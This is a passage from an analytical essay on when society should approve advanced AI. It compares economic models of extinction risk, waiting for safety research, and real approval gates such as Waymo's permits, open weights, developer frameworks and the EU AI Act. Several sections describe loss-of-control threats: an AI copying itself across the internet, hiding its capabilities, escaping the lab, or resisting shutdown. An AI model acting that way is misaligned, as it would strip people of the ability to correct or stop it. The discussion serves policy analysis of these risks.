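The left side of the second version is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, who consumes $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000. This value rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them. Society should therefore run the system until this value rises from 6 to *g*/δ, and then stop.

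With growth of 10% and an annual risk of 1%, *g*/δ is 10. If welfare is logarithmic (a risk aversion of 1), consumption has to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, before a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If risk aversion is 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is 1 today. It reaches 10 when *c* is only 1.57.

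| Risk aversion | Consumption grows by a factor of | Years of running AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the system on, whichever row describes its welfare.

Jones acknowledges that the annual risks are made up, and the result in the first row depends heavily on them. The same rule allows a total risk of about 10% if the annual risk is 1.5%, but 50% if it is 0.5%, because the system then seems safe enough to run for 140 years. With a risk aversion of 2, cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.5% raises the acceptable total risk only from about 4% to 5%.

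### A ceiling on the gains

With a risk aversion of 2, welfare in this model is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never reach 7, so even unlimited wealth would raise each year's welfare by only a sixth. Nobody should therefore accept more than a one in seven chance of extinction to get that wealth. The true cut-off is lower, because ordinary growth will raise welfare part of the way towards 7 anyway.

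Jones allows for this in a second model. Society either adopts AI, with a single immediate risk of extinction, or continues to grow at 2% a year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
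| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If welfare is exactly logarithmic in consumption, it has no upper bound, so unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is hard to disagree.

Bounded utility makes approval harder to justify here because it limits how good success can be, whereas it made approval easier to justify when it removed the infinite losses of the dismal theorem.

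Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much stricter cut-offs. In one of their scenarios, AI takes over the economy and either kills everyone at once or makes consumption grow by 30% a year. With welfare discounted at 3% a year, they find that society should accept a 45% chance of extinction if risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2. (Their text misprints the middle figure as 0.0028%.)

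The last two figures are so low largely because of how the paper values life. It sets welfare to zero at bare subsistence, and its results match a present level of consumption about 47,000 times higher than that. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption if risk aversion is 1.5, and about 47,000 if it is 2. If a year of life is instead worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones's model, the same calculation gives cut-offs of about 16% and 8%. The ceiling on welfare still lowers the acceptable risk a great deal, but much less than the published figures suggest.

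Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI system that is certain to kill everyone, but only after some years of rapid growth. At the same growth and discount rates, a planner with logarithmic welfare would build it if extinction were at least 42 years away. With a risk aversion of 1.5, extinction would have to be at least 196 years away. Few people would endorse the first choice, which follows from the discount rate. That rate gives a year of welfare a century from now only about a twentieth of the weight of a year today.

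### Longer lives

A cure for cancer gives people more years, and the ceiling on the welfare of each year doesn't limit how many years they can live. This is why halving the death rate raises the cut-offs so much in Jones's second model.

People in that model have a 1% chance of dying each year, and society discounts the future by another 1% a year, so a life is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of present welfare. If AI halves the death rate, a life is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Even if AI did not raise consumption, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or about 25%. Faster growth would raise that limit by only a few percentage points.

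Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. Suppose AI brings unlimited consumption and risk aversion is 2. If death rates stay the same, lowering the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points reduces the acceptable risk in Jones's model from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer.

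The 91% figure is based on the assumption that people who refuse AI never find another way to halve the death rate. If ordinary medicine could do it within a century, only a few generations would miss out on the extra years by refusing AI, whereas extinction would deprive all later generations of any life at all. The case for a huge gamble on behalf of the distant future is therefore much weaker than it appears from the 91% figure.

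### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and Bostrom assumes that it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 today. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

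(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, or equivalently *p* < 97%.

If it added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing superintelligence is not safe for them either. This is a fair reply to anyone who judges the risks of AI against a world in which nobody dies.

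But the 97% cut-off depends on people valuing their thousandth year nearly as much as their next one. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Some versions of the model therefore make the value of a life proportional to its length to the power of 0.74. This lowers the cut-off only to 93%, because value still has no upper limit. If the value of *x* more years were instead 1 − e^(−*x*/50), which never exceeds 1, the cut-off would be about 45%.

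### Launch now or wait?

The figure of 97% compares launching now with never launching. It leaves out the option of making superintelligence safer first. Bostrom adds that option in a second model. People should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and *r* measures how fast research lowers the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk is below 19%. This is far below 97%, though the model still counts nobody except people now alive.

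The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk today | Research removes 1% of it a year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Existing people have about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year that the launch is delayed. If the extinction risk is 20% and a year of research would halve it, waiting is clearly worthwhile. If a year of research would remove only a hundredth of the risk, people lose more by waiting than they gain. Very fast research also shortens the worthwhile wait, because it soon removes most of the risk that it can remove.

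Other assumptions lengthen or shorten these waits. If people discount later years at 3%, the eight-month wait at a 20% risk becomes 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should launch at once. If ordinary medicine raised the remaining lifespan to 200 years, they should wait about 16 years, since they would lose much less by waiting.

The speed of safety research probably won't stay constant. Until researchers have a system capable enough to launch, they can study only weaker ones. Bostrom expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months after they have one, when they can test it and use it in their research. He expects progress to slow as they solve the easier problems. In many cases, he therefore advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

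In another version, researchers test the system during the pause and launch sooner if it passes. The tests are deliberately weak. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes any one test 80% of the time, so passing a few tests is poor evidence of safety.

The advice to hurry and then pause assumes that somebody will be able to pause at the end, even though rivals may be only months behind. The model also places all the danger at launch and none in the period when researchers are studying the system. If a superintelligent system could escape from the laboratory during that period, hurrying to build it would bring the danger forward. Bostrom replies that pauses have dangers too. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, and chips may keep improving during a pause, which would make progress more sudden when it ends.

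### People who are not yet born

As his title indicates, Bostrom considers only "existing people", and he leaves later generations to future work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that this lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it. Häggström found the paper shocking partly because Bostrom's earlier work had done so much to persuade people that the far future matters.

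The omission greatly changes the answer. Suppose an official cares only about whether humanity survives, and a successful launch would end every other extinction risk. Bostrom summarises a 2021 model of this kind by Binder. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the chance that something else wipes out humanity that year. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the risk from AI is 20% today, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the official should wait 29 years, until the risk is below 1%. On the same assumptions about AI, Bostrom's formula for existing people gives a wait of eight months, after which the risk is still 19%.

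The two answers differ because 2.5% of existing people die each year, while humanity as a whole survives. If other dangers had a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, the official who cares only about survival should wait about eight years instead of 29.

Governments spend far more on living people than on people who might exist in a thousand years, so Bostrom's restriction to existing people isn't odd, but it gives later people no weight at all rather than less. Even modest concern for them would make the approval standard much stricter. If existing people would give up a tenth of their expected remaining years for the sake of everyone who comes later, then in Bostrom's model they could wait about 11 years instead of eight months, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

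Häggström also argues that the model leaves out what existing people want. In his view, most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people who care about others, and suggests that concern for children, which favours waiting, may roughly cancel out concern for elderly parents, which favours speed. However, no similar concern offsets a wish for humanity to continue.

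Unlike surgery on a consenting patient, an AI launch exposes everyone to the risk. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. People would have good reasons to vote differently, depending on how long they have left to live. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk falls to 54% for somebody with eight years left, and 13% for somebody with 60 years left. Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worst off, including the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch. An earlier launch would also expose the young to a risk they have good reason to refuse.

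Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree and that their view could lead to lower cut-offs. Taken literally, Bostrom's first comparison would also approve a launch that was sure to kill 96% of humanity if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anybody would accept that trade, which is a good reason to distrust the 97% figure even for people now alive.

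### Growing out of danger

Waiting is less attractive if the present is already dangerous. According to Bostrom, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end it but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people grow richer, they value a year of life more relative to consumption, so they should spend more on safety. Faster growth could bring that spending sooner.

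Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell later developed the argument together, showing that faster technological development can lower total risk if standing still is unsafe (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

Suppose a society faces a 1% risk of extinction each year until it is rich enough to protect itself. If that takes 100 years, its chance of extinction is 63%. If it grows twice as fast and faces the same annual risk for only 50 years, the chance falls to 39%. But if faster growth more than doubles the annual risk, it makes extinction more likely.

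This is a good argument for growth when the main dangers already exist, such as nuclear weapons, but a much weaker one when AI is both the source of the extra growth and the main danger. The protection isn't automatic either. Growiec and Prettner explain that in the later model, humanity can avoid extinction only if the share of output it devotes to safety approaches 100% quickly enough.

### Paying for safety

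Gan points out that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study only how fast technology advances, although society can also choose its direction. For example, society can put money or computing power towards making AI safer instead of stronger.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing this risk could be justified, even for people who give no weight to later generations. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, removing a 0.1% risk of extinction is worth $10,000 to each person. In the United States, 1% of GDP is about $900 per person, so ten years of such spending would cost each person about $9,000 and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least 0.09 percentage points. The calculation is weak because nobody knows how much risk the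 money would remove.

Gan studies a laboratory that initially uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% to make it safer and 45% to serve customers. As in the earlier model of racing laboratories, the most dangerous stage lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A regulator wants to lower that risk without reducing services to customers over those months by more than 11.5%.

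If customers give up the same share throughout, the share of computing power used for safety can rise to about 15%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. A better plan puts more than a third of the computing power into safety at the start and reduces that share later. Customers give up the same amount, but the risk falls to 51%. Early safety research protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models at that point. If the initial risk is 25%, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14%.

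The regulator doesn't know how well safety research works, so Gan considers 13 possibilities and uses minimax regret to choose one fixed division of computing power. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the risk under this rule is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than under the best comparable rule for a regulator who knew how well the research works. Where safety research also speeds up capability, the gap can reach 5.9 percentage points, because an informed regulator would know that customers lose less from safety research and would give it more computing power.

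A rule can have little regret and still leave a large risk. In one of the 13 cases, the danger continues after development ends, and the chosen rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. Its regret is small because no division of computing power within the customers' budget would do much better. Gan compares ways to reduce the risk but doesn't consider whether the benefits of AI justify the risk that remains.

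### Comparing the assumptions

| | Whose welfare counts | Shape of utility | Background risk | Does delay make AI safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Present and future people, discounted | Bounded if risk aversion is above 1 | Ordinary deaths only | No |
| Bostrom | People alive now | Rises with years of life, with no ceiling in the main versions | Ordinary deaths, 2.5% a year at first | Yes |
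| Growiec and Prettner | Humanity over time, discounted | Bounded if risk aversion is above 1 | None | No |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Present and future people | Bounded if risk aversion is above 1 | Extinction risk from existing technology | Spending on safety does; delay may prolong the danger |
| Gan | Customers, who may lose only a limited amount of service | Services are worth the square root of computing power | None apart from AI | Usually, but it also prolongs exposure |

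If an AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and delay can't make it safer, the choice is between launching it and refusing it for good. The models give different results. In Jones's second model, with a risk aversion of 2, launching isn't justified if the system brings only 10% growth, but it is if the system also halves the death rate. In Bostrom's comparison, launching is easily justified.

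If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the disagreement is about how long to wait. Bostrom's formula still implies an immediate launch. An official who cares only about humanity's survival, and who thinks other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending it, should wait about 22 years. As long as research keeps lowering the risk towards zero, neither approach justifies refusing forever. Jones similarly thinks his own cut-offs apply once further delay can no longer make AI safer. An official using them to justify a launch should therefore first show that more safety research would achieve little.

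## Approval gates for advanced AI in practice

Most AI products carry no risk of extinction, and it would make little sense to hold a driverless taxi to the standards that Jones and Bostrom work out for superintelligence. Governments and companies already treat different uses of AI differently, but the strictest gates don't always guard against the worst losses:

| Use | Ceiling on the loss | Can anyone undo a release? | Who decides now |
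|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | The people on or near the road | Mostly, through permits and software updates | State and federal regulators |
| Published model weights | Depends on what the model can do | No | The developer |
| Help with cyberattacks | High and disputed | The developer can cut off access, and victims can repair most systems | The developer, with an informal US government review |
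| Help with biological weapons | Nobody can state one if the germ spreads | The developer can cut off access, but nobody can recall a germ | The same |
| AI that escapes human control | Possibly extinction | Perhaps not | The same |

### Driverless cars

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. On 11 November 2026 the department changed that permit to bar the company's cars from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents that led to the decision. Three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction closure and that no cars collided. It then stopped its freeway rides in every other state (Potter,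 *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo's driverless cars have a good record overall. A study by IIHS, an insurers' research group, found that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's own figures, in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), are 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million miles, or about three fewer per million miles.

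Based on those numbers, the ban would cause roughly three more crashes with injuries each month if it moves a million miles of monthly driving from Waymo back to people and Waymo's advantage is as large on freeways as elsewhere. The true figure is probably lower, because people crash less per mile on freeways than on city streets. The insurers' study also helps little here because its data end in 2024, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

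When the study came out, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said that people should judge these cars on millions of miles of data and avoid "overreactions caused by a single viral video". But a good average over those miles doesn't show that a car will stop for a road crew, and the freeway ban followed a pattern of failures as well as a viral video. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall for much the same problem.

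Waymo can correct mistakes unusually fast because all its cars run the same software, so a flaw affects the whole fleet but one good update can fix it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company announced two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was for cars that misread police officers directing traffic, and Waymo had finished that update about two weeks before it filed the recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had no remedy yet for the other problem, closed freeway lanes. Federal investigators are also checking an update from late 2025 that should have made the cars stop for school buses with flashing lights. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed that update.

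California's restriction looks reasonable for now. It covers only the roads where the cars kept failing, and officials can lift it when Waymo shows that its next repair works. If the restriction lasted a year after a working repair, it would probably be a false refusal. Officials need good data to know when to lift it, but the insurers' study found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

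### Published weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, block a user or switch the model off, but it cannot do any of this to copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. People who have the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, often cheaply.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring 10 more in benefits than offering the same model through the company's own computers. Criminals might find a way to cause a loss of 1,000 with the model, but the company could block 95% of that loss if it kept control of the weights. Publication would therefore add 950 to the loss if criminals found a way, so it is the better choice only if the chance of that is below 10/950, or about 1%. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little danger, and the threshold is much higher.

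Before publishing two models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could become by training the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It still fell short of the level at which the company requires extra safeguards. This is the right kind of test for an irreversible release, because it measures what other people could turn the model into. But it can't account for future improvements in training methods, so a model that passes this year may become more dangerous later without any change by its developer.

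The permanence of open weights also has advantages. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone, and no company or government can cut it off. Outside researchers can study how the model works. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. That was sensible for the models of the time. But officials can only use monitoring to decide when to stop further releases. They can't undo a release that has already happened, so they have to block the first dangerous model before it is out.

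A national gate would also need foreign developers to hold back, which they may not do. If they don't, the gate mainly gives people time to prepare.

### Biology, cyberattacks and loss of control

These three dangers differ, though developers often group them together as catastrophic. AI that helps criminals find software flaws can also help software companies find and repair them first, and a business can usually restore its systems after an attack. An attack on power or water supplies could still kill many people. Defending against an engineered germ is harder, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute while the germ spreads.

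Losing control of an advanced AI system could lead to ruin. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) distinguish control, which is whether people can still correct an AI system or shut it down, from alignment, which is whether the system does what people intend. A badly aligned system that people can control may do harm, but they can then change it. A well-aligned system beyond human control would leave people with little say, though it would still treat them well. People face a hostile system they can't stop only if both control and alignment fail.

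Switching off an advanced AI system may not be simple. Druzin and colleagues suggest that a very capable system might copy itself across the internet or hide what it can do. By the time anyone tried to shut it down, power grids and banks might also depend on it so heavily that a shutdown would itself be a disaster. Such dependence can develop even if the AI isn't hostile, and it is an ordinary way for a reversible approval to become permanent, as with Breyer's half-built projects.

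Druzin and colleagues also think the danger will be hard to contain because AI is only code, which anyone with enough computing power can run. This is true of copying a model, but training the most capable models takes huge data centres that governments can find. A gate is therefore much easier to enforce before training than after the weights have spread.

### What the developers promise

The leading developers have each published a framework for what they will do as their models become more dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met these conditions.

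The timing of the gate then depends on severity. A model reaches the "High" level if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well. The earlier gate makes sense because such a model could cause harm before release if someone stole it or the company's own use of it went wrong.

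OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic harm, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation. It also recommends how well to protect a model's weights at each level, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* distinguishes a model that helps people make known chemical or biological weapons from one that helps them make new ones. The distinction is partly about whether the possible losses have a known upper limit, since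 doctors know roughly what anthrax can do, but nobody knows what a germ that doesn't exist yet could do.

All these thresholds describe what a model can do, which is easier to test than the probability that it will cause a catastrophe. But an approval decision also has to consider who can use the model. The same ability in biology is far more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one available only to a hundred vetted laboratories.

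The companies also write these rules themselves and can change them. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise, arguing that pausing while others continued could leave the least careful developers in the lead. That may be true given the competition between developers, but if companies waive an approval gate whenever a competitor goes ahead, it gives little protection when it is most needed.

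### Releasing a model to some people first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to its Claude Mythos model in a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues present this as a trial to learn about the model's risks before a wider release. They say it once seemed implausible that a company would restrict its own product for this reason.

Glasswing also had a more immediate purpose. The model was very good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted the maintainers of widely used programs to fix those flaws before criminals had similar tools. Such a delay reduces the eventual loss even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

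How much a head start reduces the danger depends on the repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list, the firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. The maintainers may have removed a larger share of the danger, since they could have dealt with the worst flaws first, but finding flaws faster than anyone can repair them is still a poor use of a head start.

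Anthropic later made limited access a regular arrangement. Its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This is partial approval, like that given to a drug only specialists may prescribe. It lets vaccine researchers use a tool that a terrorist might misuse, but it depends on Anthropic checking applicants properly and on Fable's safeguards withstanding attempts to get around them.

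Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Limited access is a useful precaution because a company can still withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in tests.

### Public rules

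The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, if they meet requirements that include human oversight and a way to stop the system. It requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and it leaves most other uses alone. A use can be "high-risk" under the Act even if its possible losses are bounded. An unfair hiring program can do serious harm, but its owner can switch it off, and a court can order compensation for the people it rejected.

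The Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately. If a developer uses more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce the dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model. The European Commission can order it withdrawn afterwards, which works if the model is on a company's computers but not if people have already copied the weights.

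Druzin and colleagues complain that the Act doesn't directly confront the risk of extinction. Its main categories don't, but the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks they should assess. The larger gap is that developers do most of the assessment themselves.

California considered a stricter gate in SB 1047. Druzin and colleagues explain that the bill would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability before training a model, and to check before release whether the model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires disclosure but no approval.

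An executive order of June 2026 set out a voluntary federal framework that called for government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. Conner considers this framework a licensing system in practice. That same month, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models under an order based on export controls, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

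The withdrawal showed that officials can recall a model within days if its developer still controls the weights. It also showed that when a gate has no published rules, developers can't design a safer product to meet its standard, and outsiders can't tell whether officials acted because of a catastrophic danger or for some other reason. Thirty days of testing may be enough to check for known skills in hacking or biology, but it won't reveal harms that build up over years of use.

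The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes much closer to a rule for ruin. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

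The case for banning superintelligence resembles the case for banning mirror cells because nobody can safely test either finished product. But a ban on mirror cells gives up little, whereas many people expect superintelligence to cure diseases and raise incomes enormously. The list of precursors matters even more, because if it covers abilities that ordinary AI products already have, the ban would give up benefits that carry no serious risk of extinction. Casar's narrower ban would give up less, though officials would still have to define when software that helps engineers write code becomes AI that builds better AI.

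### The case for precaution

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI that might cause extinction. They start from the Rio Declaration and point out that treaties and courts have applied similar reasoning beyond the environment, to food, chemicals and public health.

Druzin and colleagues cite the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to show that governments are required to act, not just allowed to. In 2011, the tribunal's seabed chamber said that governments must take precautions against damage from mining they sponsor when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues combine this duty with the right to life because human rights courts can hear complaints from people whom a government has failed to protect.

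AI has been compared to climate change in the early 1990s, when small island states urged other countries not to wait for conclusive evidence. Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The strongest reason to act early on a potentially ruinous loss is that the catastrophe itself may be the only conclusive evidence, in which case a rule that requires such evidence gives no protection.

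The legal argument is less secure. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general law, and lawyers still dispute how far it applies beyond the environment. Even if the duty exists, it doesn't specify how strict governments must be. The Rio wording requires cost-effective measures, and a government could plausibly meet it with safety tests and incident reports.

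Druzin and colleagues go much further by suggesting that no AI product should go on sale until people fully understand its possible harms. They admit that such a reversed burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to read one into a river treaty in 2010. Nobody fully understands how today's language models work, so the rule would keep even harmless products off the market. They also rely on Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which does support a margin of safety against disasters of unknown probability, but a limit on dangerous capabilities could provide that margin without banning everything else.

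On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, made a more moderate proposal. Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends letting lower-risk uses develop faster while requiring stronger tests, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. It also recommends that Europe build its own capacity to evaluate models, so it doesn't have to rely on the companies that make them. The Commission called the joint statement an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

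The advisers are right to list reversibility separately from risk, because a small but permanent step then gets extra scrutiny, while a large but correctable one need not be slow. They leave the hardest question, how much testing is enough, to whoever writes the rules.

### The case against early rules

Critics of early regulation often say that AI's benefits are certain and its extreme dangers are speculative. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thinks governments should postpone rules against existential risk until they know more. This applies the argument for keeping options open to the law. It works if officials can still act once they know more, so it is much stronger for a model whose access a company controls than for one whose weights have been published.

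prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, adds that rules can be hard to reverse as well. The essay's author, a software engineer, accepts codes and legal duties in engineering but objects to rules based on conjecture about what a technology might do. A rule made early can shape how engineers design their systems, and it may be easier to repeal the rule than to redesign everything built around it. Rules may also protect large companies from new competitors. And if regulators restrict experiments because they are uncertain, the restrictions can prevent them from ever becoming less uncertain.

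The essay proposes an observatory instead. Technical experts would collect data on how people use AI, along with reports of incidents and near misses, and pass their findings to officials with the power to restrict a use or require changes. The officials could act on evidence from tests, before anyone was hurt.

This is close to what the European advisers want, since they also ask for monitoring, incident reports and lessons from near misses. The disagreement is about what to do before there is evidence. For driverless cars, the observatory is clearly the better approach, and the freeway ban is roughly how it would work in practice. But the observatory can't deal with a release that nobody can recall, or with a catastrophe that comes without warning. The essay makes an exception for dangers with a "credible technical basis", and a test in which a model helps beginners make a dangerous virus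 would surely qualify. Someone who accepts the essay's argument can therefore still want a gate before such a model's weights are published.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. That would give people time to notice problems. They recommend resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm from any source. For example, a model often can't tell whether an email it writes is advertising or part of a fraud, so they would rather improve email filters than rely on the model to tell the difference.

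They also argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands could increase the danger, because it concentrates power and because one flaw can affect everyone if they all depend on the same two or three models. This is a serious objection to a licensing system whose requirements only the richest companies can meet. Many measures for resilience, such as repairing old software or monitoring sewage for new germs, are worth paying for whether or not the worst fears about AI are right.

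Resilience has the same limit as Wildavsky's trial and error, because nobody recovers from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that people don't know whether it can happen, and they expect human control to develop along with AI. If they are right, resilience is the better general policy. But if AI can improve itself much faster than institutions adapt, resilience would fail to prevent a loss that can't be reversed. Druzin and colleagues concede that self-improvement might slow down and stop, so neither side can rule out the other's account.

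### Facts about the loss, and values

Much of this dispute is about whether the loss is bounded. Suppose two officials agree that an AI system would bring a benefit of 100 if it is safe. One thinks the worst loss is 1,000 and would approve the system if the chance of harm is below about 9%. The other thinks the loss could reach a million and would approve it only if the chance is below 0.01%. Their thresholds differ by a factor of about 900, even if they share the same values. If they agreed on a loss of 1,000 but one of them counted harm twice as heavily as benefit, their thresholds would be 9% and 5%.

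The two sides disagree partly about facts. They dispute whether small failures will come before a catastrophic one, whether people will be able to shut a system down, and whether restrictions prevent the research that would answer these questions. Evidence can help with each question. Tests can check whether a model evades shutdown in a controlled setting, and a record of near misses can show whether warnings usually come early enough to act on.

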